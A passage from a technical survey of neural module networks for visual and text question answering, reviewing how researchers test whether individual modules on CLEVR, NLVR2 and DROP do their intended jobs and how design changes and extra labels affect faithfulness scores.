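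*Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, 2021) describes a similar case, where a `relate[left]` module could learn to perform the `filter[red]` step that follows it. Neither case requires BERT. The word vectors in the 2017 network describe single words, but the parser sets how much of each word a module receives, and it can give `find` a word that belongs to a later step. One picture shows that this can happen, but not how often.

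### Modules with no built-in job

*Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) replaced task-specific module designs with generic ones. Every module with one input applies two convolution layers and adds the result to the input. It receives and returns 128 maps of 14 × 14 cells, or 25,088 numbers, whereas a single attention map on that grid has 196. The function's name only determines which weights to load. The design doesn't force a colour filter to output a set of objects, and the output is large enough to carry other information about the scene to later modules.

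Trained with gold programs for all 700,000 training questions, this network answered 96.9% of the test questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for crowd workers. Its accuracy was 95.4% with 18,000 programs and 88.6% with 9,000. It needed some gold programs for much the same reason as the End-to-End Module Network did.

To find out what the modules had learned, Johnson and colleagues measured how sensitive the answer scores were to a small change in each cell of the final feature map, and overlaid the results on the image. They began with a short question and lengthened it one module at a time. The pictures highlighted the right objects even for complicated descriptions. Swapping one module for another (purple for blue, left for right, "and" for "or") changed both the picture and the answer. The researchers concluded that the modules "do in fact perform their intended functions".

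The swaps are good evidence that the purple and blue modules affect the answer differently, but the conclusion that they perform their intended functions goes beyond that evidence. Each picture comes from the last feature map, after all the modules have run, so it shows only the result of the whole program. If `relate` did half of the filtering, the final picture could look the same. Lengthening the question doesn't reveal the intermediate outputs of a single program either, because each longer question produces a separate, complete program with its own answer.

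Gradients are a less reliable way to picture what an intermediate step computed. Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, drew them for a step that should pick out a brown cylinder and found the picture unreliable. It also changed when they replaced a later colour-query module with a size-query module, although the step had computed the same thing. Gradients run backwards from the answer, so the picture of an early step depends on the steps after it. CLEVR can also be used to test such pictures. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, compared the output of ten heatmap methods with the true objects, and some of their results contradicted earlier comparisons.

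### Scoring the attention masks

Mascharka and colleagues kept the parser of Johnson and colleagues but redesigned the modules. The modules that locate objects pass on only an attention mask, which gives each cell of the image a weight between 0 and 1. An `Attention[red]` module multiplies the image features by the mask it receives, applies a few convolution layers, and returns a new mask. The weights do not have to sum to 1, so two red objects can both get full weight. `And` and `Or` combine two masks without trained parameters. In each cell, `And` takes the smaller weight and `Or` takes the larger. A `Query` module multiplies the image features by the mask and extracts a colour, a shape or a count.

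Trained with gold programs, the network reached 98.7% accuracy, but its masks were noisy, with small weights scattered over the background. Mascharka and colleagues think the `Query` modules had learned to ignore the background because it contains no objects, so no error signal pushed those weights to zero. They added a small penalty on the sum of the mask weights. In a further version, they doubled the grid resolution to 28 × 28 because neighbouring objects had run together.

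They also scored the masks. They made 1,000 images and 10,000 questions with the CLEVR generator, and for each `Attention` module they tested whether the centre of mass of an attended region fell on an object that the step should return. Precision is roughly the share of attended regions that land on a correct object, and recall the share of correct objects that a region covers.

| Version | Precision | Recall | Answer accuracy |
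|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.41 | 0.86 | 98.7% |
| With penalty on stray attention | 0.90 | 0.92 | 98.5% |
| With penalty and finer grid | 0.98 | 0.99 | 99.1% |

The penalty more than doubled precision, while accuracy fell by 0.2 points. On accuracy alone, the first two networks would have looked about equal.

The figure of 0.41 looks worse than it is, because the original network rarely marked the wrong object. Its precision was 0.95 when Mascharka and colleagues left out the background. Its recall was lower, with one in seven of the objects that a step should have returned left unmarked, yet only 1.3% of the answers were wrong. Some of these misses may come from the coarse grid, where two close objects can merge into one region with its centre between them.

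This kind of penalty favours small masks regardless of what they cover. It cannot teach a module which objects to return, and it is smaller for a module that leaves out half of the correct objects. This did no harm on CLEVR, where recall rose along with precision. In the text network, the same penalty would favour a `find` module that returns only the longest field goal.

This is still the best evidence from any of the four networks, because it compares many outputs with the truth. It covers only the `Attention` modules, which are the simplest. For `Relate` and `Same`, which move attention from one object to others, Mascharka and colleagues show selected examples. `Query` and `Compare` return blocks of features that have no natural form as an image, so nobody can tell from the masks whether a counting step counts. The score is also a loose test of shape, because a blurred region passes if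 its centre is in the right place.

A high score holds only for scenes like those in the test. When Mascharka and colleagues trained the network on images with cubes in only four colours, `Attention[cube]` missed a cyan cube, a colour no training cube had, and put some weight on a brown cylinder.

### The same accuracy without any modules

By 2018 several networks without named modules had matched or beaten most of the modular ones. Mascharka and colleagues list a relation network at 95.5%, a network called FiLM at 97.6%, and MAC, which repeats one general-purpose step, at 98.9%. A network with no `filter` can therefore answer nearly every CLEVR question, and high accuracy in a network that has one is poor evidence that the module filters. (The same list gives the End-to-End Module Network 88.8%, where Hu and colleagues report 83.7%. The higher figure is the average of its four attribute-comparison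 scores, so it is probably a copying error.)

A CLEVR answer reveals little about the steps that produced it. There are only 28 possible answers (the numbers 0 to 10, yes, no, and fifteen sizes, colours, materials and shapes), while a program can be 20 functions long. The test questions also come from the same 90 templates as the training questions, so if two modules split a computation in an odd way that works for those templates, no test question will expose it. Berlot-Attwell points out that generic modules failed on CLOSURE, a set of recombined CLEVR questions, even with gold programs, and takes this as a reason to doubt that they do what their names describe.

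### Asking people to follow the steps

Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, replaced the random draw with a weighted average, so the whole network can be trained by ordinary gradients without program labels. At each step the network runs every module and averages the results, using weights that the parser predicts. It keeps the intermediate maps on a stack, from which later modules take their inputs. Without program labels, the new network reached 93.0% on CLEVR, against 69.0% for the 2017 network, and the network with generic modules did not converge. With program labels, the new network reached 96.5%.

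An average of all modules is not a readable program, but when the network was trained without program labels, the top module at each step typically had over 98% of the weight. The printed steps show only this module. When Hu and colleagues made the network use only the top module, its accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.0%, so the printed program leaves out something that mattered for a few answers. They also merged `count`, `exist` and `describe` into a single `Answer` module that reads image features, whereas a count in the 2017 network had depended on the attention map alone.

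Earlier authors had often called modular networks interpretable, but Hu and colleagues knew of nobody who had tested the claim on people. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and compared their network with MAC, which also produces attention over words and image at each of its twelve steps. One group of tasks showed workers 200 examples per model, with the attention maps, the most attended words and the final answer, and asked them to rate how clear the reasoning was from 1 to 4. In the other, workers saw the steps without the answer and guessed whether the model had answered correctly. Each model contributed 100 successes and 100 failures, so random guessing would score 50%.

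| Model | Answer accuracy | Clarity (1 to 4) | Failures and successes guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack network, with program labels | 96.5% | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 |
| Stack network, without program labels | 93.0% | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 |
| MAC | 98.9% | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 |

The workers rated the version with program labels the clearest, but they could not reliably tell when it would fail. Hu and colleagues suspect that it had learned to output the expert's program while solving the problem another way. If so, its program is a clear example of what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausible but unfaithful.

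The study is too small to settle which network's failures people could predict best. The ranges in the last column are 95% confidence intervals, and the one for the version with program labels includes 50%, which is chance. The two versions differ by 8 points, with a margin of error of nearly 10, and the label-free version leads MAC by even less. The safest reading is that people did somewhat better than chance with the label-free network. They rated both stack networks much clearer than MAC, by about one point on a four-point scale, but that rating measures how easily a person can follow the steps. Guessing failures is a harder test, since the steps have to help a person predict the model's behaviour. It still doesn't reveal what any module computed, because a messy map can warn a worker of trouble whichever module caused it. Hu and colleagues could have checked every map in the same 200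 examples against the scene record.

### Scoring every step

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *CLEVR-Ref+*, came closest to the strict check, but on a different task. They turned CLEVR's questions into descriptions, such as "The green cylinders to the left of the brown sphere", and trained a network to mark the pixels of the objects described. The network uses the generic modules of Johnson and colleagues, followed by a `Segment` module that turns the last block of 128 maps into one mask. The generic modules all return blocks of the same size, so after training they could attach `Segment` to any step to get its mask. They compared each mask with the true one by intersection over union, the area the two masks share divided by the area they cover together.

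With gold programs, the network's final masks scored 0.816, and its intermediate masks were also good except after the `Unique` module, which should pass on the single object it receives. There the score dropped by 0.66 on average, and the mask often seemed to cover everything except the object. The masks were normal again one module later. Liu and colleagues guess that the network uses `Unique` to prepare the input for the next module, which is always `Same` or `Relate`.

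The training setup may explain this. When a description ends with a filter, the filter's output goes straight into `Segment`, and training compares the result with the true mask. `Unique`, the one module whose behavior didn't match its name, never comes last, so its output never went into `Segment` before the test. That output still encoded the object, since the next module recovered it, but in a form that `Segment` could not decode.

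Mascharka and colleagues had already scored one type of module before Liu and colleagues reported what they call the first direct and quantitative proof that neural modules behave as intended. That result applies to a network trained on masks of the right objects, which are far more informative labels than words. Liu and colleagues suspect that the steps of networks trained on CLEVR's questions look worse than the networks' accuracy would suggest because training uses words and the inspection uses image regions. They say their method would not work on those networks, since final modules such as `Count` discard the positions needed for a mask.

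Another of their tests is less reassuring than they make it sound. They gave the network 10,000 descriptions that fitted nothing in the scene, such as a red sphere when there was none. In most cases the network marked something anyway. It left the image unmarked in a little over a quarter of cases and marked at most eight pixels in a little over a third.

### Later checks

When Subramanian and colleagues introduced module-wise faithfulness in 2020, they wrote that earlier work had examined intermediate outputs only qualitatively, citing the 2018 stack network. That is fair for most of the CLEVR networks, but Mascharka and colleagues had reported precision and recall, and Liu and colleagues had reported step scores. Subramanian and colleagues computed their own module-wise scores on photographs and text.

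Some later work on CLEVR checked the program instead. Vani, Schwarzer and Lu (2021) found in *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA* that well-structured programs do not emerge by themselves when a network learns programs and modules together. They borrowed a training method from theories of how languages gain structure as new learners acquire them. With few program labels, a network trained this way recovered CLEVR's gold programs better than the same network trained without the method.

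Papers still use pictures to show where a model attends. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025) describes a model that splits a CLEVR image into slots, each meant to hold one object, though it is not a module network. Its appendix shows two kinds of map for the slots. The attention weights, which the model uses to compute each slot, often cover only a small part of an object, while the masks it uses to reconstruct the image cover nearly all of it. A score against the scene record would therefore depend heavily on which map and which measure were used. For example, a small patch in the middle of a cube would pass the centre-of-mass test of Mascharka and colleagues but do badly on the overlap measure of Liu and colleagues.

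## How is a single module's output checked, and what did the checks find?

Web photographs and football reports have no scene record, so to check a module on them, someone has to mark what it should have returned. Subramanian and colleagues did this in 2020 for samples of NLVR2 and DROP, which let them score modules on language that people had written. They also released the labels.

### Marking the correct outputs

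For the photographs, experts took 536 sentences from NLVR2's development set and drew boxes for every use of the modules `find`, `filter`, `with-relation` and `relocate`. The `with-relation` module keeps the objects that stand in a given relation to other objects, and `relocate` moves from one object to another, such as from a dog to its tongue. For "All the dogs are black" and the two dogs of the earlier example, the labels are two boxes for `find[dogs]` and one for `filter[black]`. For DROP, the researchers labelled 215 development questions with a gold program and the spans (stretches of consecutive words) that each module should pick out. Both networks run the gold program during the test, which rules out parser mistakes.

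The gold programs also have faults, because a script built the NLVR2 ones from the crowd workers' decompositions. For "the right image contains a brown dog with its tongue extended", the program finds the brown dog twice, moves from one copy to its tongue, keeps the tongue if it is exposed, and then uses `with-relation` to join the tongue to the other copy. Subramanian and colleagues point out that the join is unnecessary. Such programs make learning harder because they use `with-relation` where no relation is needed. Other sentences, such as one about two "virtually identical" desserts, need comparisons that the modules cannot express.

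The researchers do not report how often two annotators agreed. Some of the gap between a module's output and its label may therefore come from uncertainty about the label, such as where the box around a patch of grass should end.

### Scoring boxes

Annotators can draw a box anywhere, but the network can only choose among the boxes that the object detector proposes. Subramanian and colleagues count a proposed box and an annotated box as matching if their intersection over union exceeds 0.5. Two boxes of equal size, one shifted sideways by a third of its width, lie exactly on that limit. A module selects a proposed box by giving it a probability above 0.5. The scores are then

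- precision = selected boxes that match an annotated box ÷ all selected boxes
- recall = annotated boxes that match a selected box ÷ all annotated boxes
- F1 = 2 · precision · recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the annotator drew a box around each of two dogs for `find[dogs]`. The module selects two overlapping boxes around the first dog and one box around a sofa, and misses the second dog. Precision is 2/3, recall is 1/2, and F1 is 0.57.

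Precision counts proposed boxes and recall counts annotated ones, because a detector often proposes several boxes for the same dog. If five proposals matched one annotated box and recall counted proposals, recall could reach 5. Dividing by the five proposals instead would give a module that selected only the best one a recall of 1/5, even though it had found the dog.

The reported precision, recall and F1 are each averages of per-sentence scores, so the reported F1 can't be calculated from the other two. For example, suppose a module selects only one of the ten correct boxes for one sentence (precision 1, recall 0.1) and nearly every box for another (precision 0.05, recall 1). Its average precision is 0.53 and its average recall is 0.55, but its average F1 is only 0.14.

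### Scoring words

A text module's attention weights over the paragraph add up to 1. If people marked N spans for a module, its score is

I = − Σₙ log( Σⱼ pⱼ )

The inner sum adds the weights of the words in span n, and the outer sum runs over the spans. A lower score is better. Suppose the paragraph mentions two field goals, and `find` puts 0.6 of its weight on one and 0.05 on the other. With natural logarithms, the spans contribute 0.51 and 3.00, for a total of 3.51. Most of the total comes from the field goal that got little weight.

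A perfect module would put half its weight on each of two correct spans and score 2 · log 2 = 1.39. The best possible score for N spans is N · log N, which is 0 for one span, 3.30 for three and 8.05 for five. A flawless `find` on a question with five field goals therefore scores worse than a `find` that puts only 1% of its weight on the correct span in a question with one correct span (4.61). Dividing the score by N and then subtracting log N would make 0 the best value for every question.

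Different failures can also produce the same score. In a report with three field goals, a `find` that does the comparison itself, which is another module's job, and puts 0.98 on the longest and 0.01 on each of the others scores 9.23. A `find` that has hardly learned to find field goals, putting about 0.046 on each and scattering the remaining 86% over the rest of the paragraph, gets the same score.

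### What the basic networks scored

The basic network for photographs, which used the flexible `count`, answered correctly about as often as LXMERT, the pretrained model that supplied its vectors, but its modules' outputs were mostly wrong.

| Photographs (NLVR2) | Answer accuracy | F1, all modules | `find` | `filter` | `with-relation` | `relocate` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT alone | 71.7% | – | – | – | – | – |
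| Basic module network | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Best score the proposed boxes allow | – | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The half-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance if Subramanian and colleagues measured it on the 5,772 development sentences for which they had programs, since the standard error would be about 0.6 points. The modular network shows no clear loss in accuracy, but its faithfulness score of 0.11 is only about an eighth of the highest score it could have reached with the boxes it had.

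Precision and recall both averaged 0.39, so the score of 0.11 means that sentences with good precision tended to have bad recall, and vice versa. When the researchers pooled the boxes from all the sentences, precision dropped to 0.069, or about one correct box in every fourteen selected, so the modules must have selected large numbers of irrelevant boxes on some sentences. Judging from these scores, cases like the correct count of three over meaningless boxes seem to have been common.

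On DROP, the text network trained with program labels for 4,000 questions scored 65.3 on answers. This is also called F1, but it measures the overlap in words between the predicted and the correct answer, on a scale up to 100. Its modules scored as follows:

| Text (DROP), lower is better | All modules | `find` | `filter` | `relocate` | `find-max-num`, `find-min-num` | `find-num`, `find-date` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
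| Network with program labels | 11.2 | 13.7 | 16.9 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 13.0 |

A module's score depends on how many spans it has to return, so these scores alone don't show that `relocate` works well and `find` works badly. `relocate` usually looks for one thing, such as the player who made a kick. With one span, a score of 1.5 corresponds to a typical weight of about 22% on the right words, which is far from perfect. `find` often has to return several events, so even a faithful `find` would have a higher score. Subramanian and colleagues computed a best possible score for the photographs but not for DROP, so it is unclear how much of `find`'s 11.2 is avoidable. Some of it certainly is, because variants of the same network scored much lower on the same 215 questions.

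### Which objects the modules missed

Some of the failures occurred because the objects are rare in NLVR2. Subramanian and colleagues found that `find` had an average score of 0.71 for dogs, which are common in the dataset, but only 0.29 for barbells, 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins. These figures probably come from the most faithful network they built, because the basic one averaged only 0.12 on `find`.

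Box size also affects the scores. The boxes that people drew covered 19% of the image on average for `find` and `filter`, 15% for `with-relation`, and only 7% for `relocate`, which often has to locate a tongue or an animal's spots. A small error in the position of a small box can push the overlap below 0.5, so `relocate` has the lowest ceiling of the four modules, 0.75. Things without clear edges, such as water, grass and ground, also scored low because a box fits them badly.

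These explanations account for a missed safety pin, but not for the missed llamas, which are large and easy to box. The score alone could not have distinguished the two cases. Only the second run, with the other words blanked out, suggested that the context was the reason the llamas were missed.

### How far the scores depend on the scoring

A network's score depends heavily on choices unrelated to the network. Subramanian and colleagues calculated the photograph scores in four ways and reported all of them.

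| How the F1 is computed | Basic network | Best score the boxes allow |
|---|---|---|
| Average over sentences | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| All boxes pooled | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Average over single uses of a module, with each image counted separately | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Average over sentences, ignoring near misses | 0.25 | 0.89 |

In the last version, a selected box lowers precision only if it has almost no overlap with any annotated box. The researchers added it after noticing that the usual rule lowers precision even when a box covers the right object but its overlap falls just short of 0.5. This version can be too lenient, since a box around the whole photograph also overlaps the dog.

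The 0.39 probably has a different cause. A module is often run on an image where the correct output is empty, and a module that selects nothing there may get a perfect score. The `with-relation` score is consistent with this, because it falls from 0.61 in that version to 0.07 when all the boxes are pooled.

The basic network had the lowest overall F1 of the six in all four versions, so we can safely conclude that it is the least faithful. Comparisons of single modules are less reliable. The basic network's `relocate` module had the best score of the six when averaged over sentences (0.27), but less than half the best score when pooled (0.05 against 0.11).

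Scores can be compared within one table, where all the networks answer the same questions, but not across papers. In 2021, Gupta and colleagues used the same text annotations and the same kind of metric, on which lower is better, to test a text network trained on a different subset of DROP. Their baseline scored 46.3, compared with 11.2 the year before, but this doesn't show that the networks had become four times worse. The 46.3 is larger than the score of any single module type in the same table (they run from 0.9 to 30.6), so it can't be an average of them, and Gupta and colleagues may have added up the modules of each program. The 11.2 lies within the range of its own module scores, as an average should. The mix of questions also affects the score. On a subset with only longest, shortest and counting questions, the 2021 baseline scored 110.4. Most of those questions require `find` to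 return every field goal or touchdown, and each extra span raises both the best possible score and the penalty for missing one.

### Labels without annotators

Drawing boxes for every step of a program is slow, which is why the labelled sets are so small. Trott, Xiong and Socher tried a quicker check on a counting model in 2018. As Subramanian and colleagues describe it, they took the known label of each box the model counted and scored how close it was in meaning to the words of the question. That works for counting questions, which have one step to check, but it wouldn't distinguish `find[dogs]` from `filter[black]`.

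*Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2023) takes the correct outputs from an existing record of the objects in each photograph and feeds them to the modules during training. The boxes in the record differ from those the detector proposes, so the two sets must again be matched, and the choice of matching method changes which outputs count as correct. For some modules, no correct output can be extracted from the record.

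Researchers who design a task themselves can evaluate a network's modules without checking their outputs. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) uses tasks with known rules and measures whether a network leaves some modules nearly unused, and whether each module specializes in particular rules or all of them contribute about equally to every rule. These measures would detect a network in which one module does everything, but they would do little to detect a `find` module that always handles the finding step and always returns the wrong dogs. They also can't be used on NLVR2 or DROP, whose sentences have no known underlying rules.

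### Does the answer depend on the step?

A perfect module score does not show that the rest of the network uses the output, or that it uses the output only as the program describes. The score depends only on which values pass the 0.5 cut-off, not on how they differ beyond that. If `find[dogs]` gives the black dog 0.9 and the brown dog 0.6, both count as selected and the score is perfect, but a flexible later module could read the colour from the difference.

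Testing whether people can use the steps does not show whether the steps are faithful. Hu and colleagues had workers guess from the steps whether a network's answer was right. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the weakness of such tests with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would learn to spot its errors and would do better with the highlights than without them, even though the highlighted text played no part in its decisions.

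Research on concept bottleneck models has studied the problem more directly. These models first predict named concepts, such as whether the person in a picture is young, and then compute the final label from them. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that concepts can be accurate and still carry information that does not belong to them, which is called leakage. In one example, a model improves its score for the label "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

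Its test for leakage starts with the concepts whose true values are least related to the label. It trains one simple classifier to predict the label from the true values of these concepts and another from the model's values. If the second classifier is much more accurate, the model's values contain extra information about the label. The same test could be applied to `find[dogs]` by predicting the answer once from its output and once from the boxes that people drew.

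A more direct test is to change a module's output and check whether the answer changes accordingly. For "All the dogs are black", this could mean setting the brown dog's probability in the output of `find[dogs]` to 0. Under the program, both counts should then be 1 and the answer should change to True. If the answer stays False, a later module is using information from elsewhere, probably the flexible `count`. Subramanian and colleagues did not run such a test.

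*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) turns this idea into a procedure, the interchange intervention, in four steps:

1. Run the network on one input, the source, and store the value at some point inside it.
2. Run it on another input, the base, with the stored value put in at the same point.
3. Work out what the answer would be if the network followed the intended reasoning and received the same swap.
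4. Count a success if the two answers agree.

The success rates include only swaps that change the network's answer. Otherwise, a network that ignores the swapped value would be counted as successful whenever the intended answer stayed the same. The paper applies this test to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and finds a subset of examples on which the models compute a relation between two phrases and use it for their prediction. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same swaps as a training signal.

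A module network has a labelled place for each intermediate value, so researchers don't have to search for it as they would in an ordinary network. Box probabilities from one photograph can't be reused in another, because the boxes are in different places, so an output of `find` has to be edited in place. A count can be swapped between photographs, but this tests very little, because only fixed arithmetic such as `equal` comes after it.

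Papers disagree on how leakage affects tests like these. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that models with leakage behave erratically when people change their concepts. Correcting a concept can even lower accuracy, because it removes the extra information the model was relying on. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage does not necessarily have this effect, though only some of its leaky models kept improving as people corrected their concepts. The conditions it names include that the correction leaves the leaked information in place and that the values for each concept sit in their own part of the representation. On this account, a `find` that leaks colour might still be safe to correct, but this would need testing. A module's score alone doesn't show whether the network would follow a correction.

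### Changing the photograph instead

For visual question answering in general, Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, leave the network alone and change its input. They ask each question three times: with all the objects in the photograph, with only the relevant ones, and with only the irrelevant ones. The model passes on a question if

answer(all) = answer(relevant) and answer(all) ≠ answer(irrelevant)

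The second condition matters because a model that ignored the photograph would always pass the first. Passing does not depend on whether the answer is correct, so a model can pass with a wrong answer based on the right objects.

This check measures dependence without access to the model's steps, so it also works for networks that have none. However, it can't detect a fault between two modules. If `find` does the filtering that `filter` should do, the network's answer still depends on the dogs, so the network can pass. On NLVR2, the check would even fail some perfect networks. When "All the dogs are black" is true, removing the dogs doesn't change the answer, because the program then compares 0 with 0 and still returns True.

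To check their measure, Reich and colleagues used three established methods to rank the objects in each photograph by how much the UpDn model relied on them, then scored how well each ranking put the relevant objects at the top. Under all three methods, questions that passed scored higher than questions that failed, as hoped, but the scores varied widely between methods. For questions that passed, the match was 60.9% using the model's attention weights, 29.8% using a method that leaves out one object at a time, and 10.4% using a gradient method. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where faithfulness tests rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions about the same explanation.

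## Which module designs and extra labels make modules do their own job?

After scoring the basic networks, Subramanian and colleagues changed them one part at a time and scored each version on the same annotated examples. The design changes removed information or freedom that had let one module do another's work, and the other changes added labels for individual steps during training. On photographs, the two kinds of change together raised the faithfulness score from 0.11 to 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.89 possible with the detector's boxes, while accuracy fell from 71.2% to 68.7%.

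### Three ways to count boxes

Every NLVR2 program in these experiments contains `count`. Even a sentence that only claims something exists needs `count`, because the network tests existence by checking whether a count is at least one. The training signal for `find` and `filter` therefore passes through `count`. Layer-count, the flexible version of `count` in the basic network, weakens that signal because it can count from the boxes' visual features.

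Sum-count has no features and no trained layers:

count = Σᵢ pᵢ

If the count is too low, only higher box probabilities can raise it, so the correction goes straight to `find` and `filter`. The sum is rarely a whole number. The network treats it as the mean of a bell curve and gives each whole number from 0 to 72 the area of the curve around it. (The limit is 72 because the detector proposes 36 boxes in each of the two photographs.)

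A plain sum of box probabilities makes two kinds of mistake. Detectors often propose several boxes for one dog, and the sum counts them all. Small probabilities also add up, so twenty boxes at 5% each count as one object. If every dog has two boxes, the sum can give the wrong answer for "There are two dogs" but not for "All the dogs are black", because both counts double and `equal` still holds. Training can correct the count while making the box probabilities wrong. For example, three boxes on one dog give the right count of 1 if each has a probability of one third, but none then passes the 0.5 cut-off, so the dog is scored as missed. This may be why Sum-count had the highest precision of the six networks (0.49) and the lowest recall (0.31).

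Graph-count lies between the two. Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2018), in *Learning to Count Objects in Natural Images for Visual Question Answering*, designed it because ordinary attention loses the number of objects. If a photograph shows one cat, the cat's box gets a weight of 1. If it shows two identical cats, each box gets 0.5, and the weighted average of their features is the same as for one cat. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute the count from the weights and the positions of the boxes alone. Write aᵢ for the weight of box i. The calculation has four steps:

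1. Make a table with the entries Aᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ. The entries add up to (Σaᵢ)², so the square root of the total would be the plain sum.
2. Multiply each entry by Dᵢⱼ = 1 − IoU(i, j), where IoU is the intersection over union of the two boxes. This removes the entries that pair two boxes on the same object, and also the diagonal, which pairs each box with itself.
3. Look for boxes whose remaining rows are identical, since these lie on the same object. Set sᵢ to 1 divided by the number of such boxes, and multiply each entry by sᵢsⱼ.
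4. Put the diagonal back with the entries sᵢaᵢ², add up the table and take the square root.

Suppose boxes 1 and 2 are identical and contain one dog, box 3 contains another, and all three have a weight of 1. Sum-count returns 3. In Graph-count, the table starts with nine entries of 1, and the second step keeps only the four that pair box 3 with box 1 or box 2. Boxes 1 and 2 have the same row, so s is ½ for each of them and 1 for box 3. The four entries shrink to ½ each and sum to 2. The diagonal adds ½ + ½ + 1 = 2. The total is 4, and its square root is 2, the correct count.

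Real boxes overlap partly and real weights lie between 0 and 1, so Graph-count learns a few curves that adjust the entries. Every curve starts at 0, ends at 1 and never falls. Zhang and colleagues intend this to guarantee that a higher weight cannot lower the count. The module has fewer than 300 parameters.

| Photographs (NLVR2), no labels for steps | Answer accuracy | F1, all modules | `find` | `filter` | `with-relation` | `relocate` | Precision, all modules | Recall, all modules |
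|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-count (the basic network) | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Graph-count, other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.51 |

Taking the visual features away from `count` more than doubled the overall faithfulness score. Graph-count recovered 1.2 of the 2.8 points of accuracy that Sum-count had lost, but it was no more faithful than Sum-count: its `find` scored the same and its other three modules scored lower. This makes sense, because even a perfect `count` only constrains how many objects the earlier modules return. For example, boxes around any two separate objects would make the model judge "There are two dogs" to be true.

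### Hiding the other words

To stop leaks like the one in the llama example, Subramanian and colleagues blanked out every word that a module should not attend to before LXMERT computed the module's input. For `filter[red](find[car])`, `find` then gets a vector computed from "car" and the photograph but not "red".

With Graph-count, this raised recall from 0.39 to 0.51 and lowered precision from 0.37 to 0.29. The higher recall is roughly what one would expect if `find` had stopped leaving out the cars that were not red, but it evidently selected more wrong boxes too. Most of the improvement was in `find`, while `relocate` got worse. Accuracy fell to 67.3%, the lowest of the six networks. LXMERT was trained on whole sentences, and some words need context to be understood. For example, "bat" alone could mean an animal, and only the rest of the sentence makes it clear that the photograph should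 show a baseball bat.

The method needs no labels for module outputs, but it does need the words that belong to each module to be identified. For NLVR2, crowd workers had marked these words for each step of their decompositions. A learned parser usually gives every word some weight, so one would have to choose a cut-off below which a word counts as hidden.

### Taking modules out of the text network

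Sum-count has no equivalent for text, because the text network's attention weights always add up to 1, whether the paragraph mentions one field goal or five. The design changes for DROP affected which modules the network included.

| Text (DROP) | Answer F1 | All modules, lower is better | `find` | `filter` | `relocate` | `find-max-num`, `find-min-num` | `find-num`, `find-date` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
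| With `extract-answer`, no program labels | 63.5 | 9.5 | 13.3 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 9.9 |
| Without `extract-answer`, no program labels | 60.8 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Program labels | 65.3 | 11.2 | 13.7 | 16.9 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 13.0 |
| Program labels, without sorting and comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 | 9.6 | 11.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 10.6 |
| Program labels and module-output labels | 65.7 | 6.5 | 7.6 | 10.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 7.6 |

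Removing `extract-answer`, the module that predicts an answer directly, improved every type of module without any extra labels. It also lowered the answer score by 2.7 points, since some questions then had no suitable program. Gupta and colleagues had met the same problem in 2019, when they added a module for addition and subtraction and ran their network on all of DROP. It scored 65.4, against 72.8 for MTMSN, a reading-comprehension model without modules. Most of the mistakes they examined came from questions that needed a module the network lacked. For example, "Which quarterback threw the most touchdown passes?" requires a tally for each player. For some questions, they could not see how to design an interpretable module.

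The evidence that sorting and comparison modules are crucial to faithfulness is weaker than Subramanian and colleagues suggest. They write that faithfulness "deteriorates significantly to 8.4" without these modules (lower scores are more faithful). That is worse than the 6.5 of the network with module-output labels, but better than the 11.2 of the ordinary network with program labels, which was less faithful on every type of module except `relocate`. Their conclusion follows only if the network without sorting modules also had module-output labels, which they do not state. It is still plausible that `find` takes over the work of a missing sorting module.

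The network trained with program labels, which specify the modules to run, was also less faithful than both networks trained without them (11.2 against 9.5 and 6.9). Subramanian and colleagues do not comment on this. One possible reason is that several of the handwritten patterns that supplied the programs cover questions about the longest or shortest touchdown or field goal. On those questions, the soft `find-max-num` rewards a `find` that returns only the longest or shortest one, so more training on that program could make `find` worse.

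### Keeping numbers near their events

A remedy that needs neither labels nor new modules is to add an assumption about the text to the training objective. In early experiments with their 2019 network, Gupta and colleagues found that `find-num`, `find-date` and `relocate` often put high weight on words far from the event in question. They added a loss that rewards these modules for staying close. For `find-num` it is

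H = − Σᵢ log( Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · 1{ number j is within 10 words of word i } )

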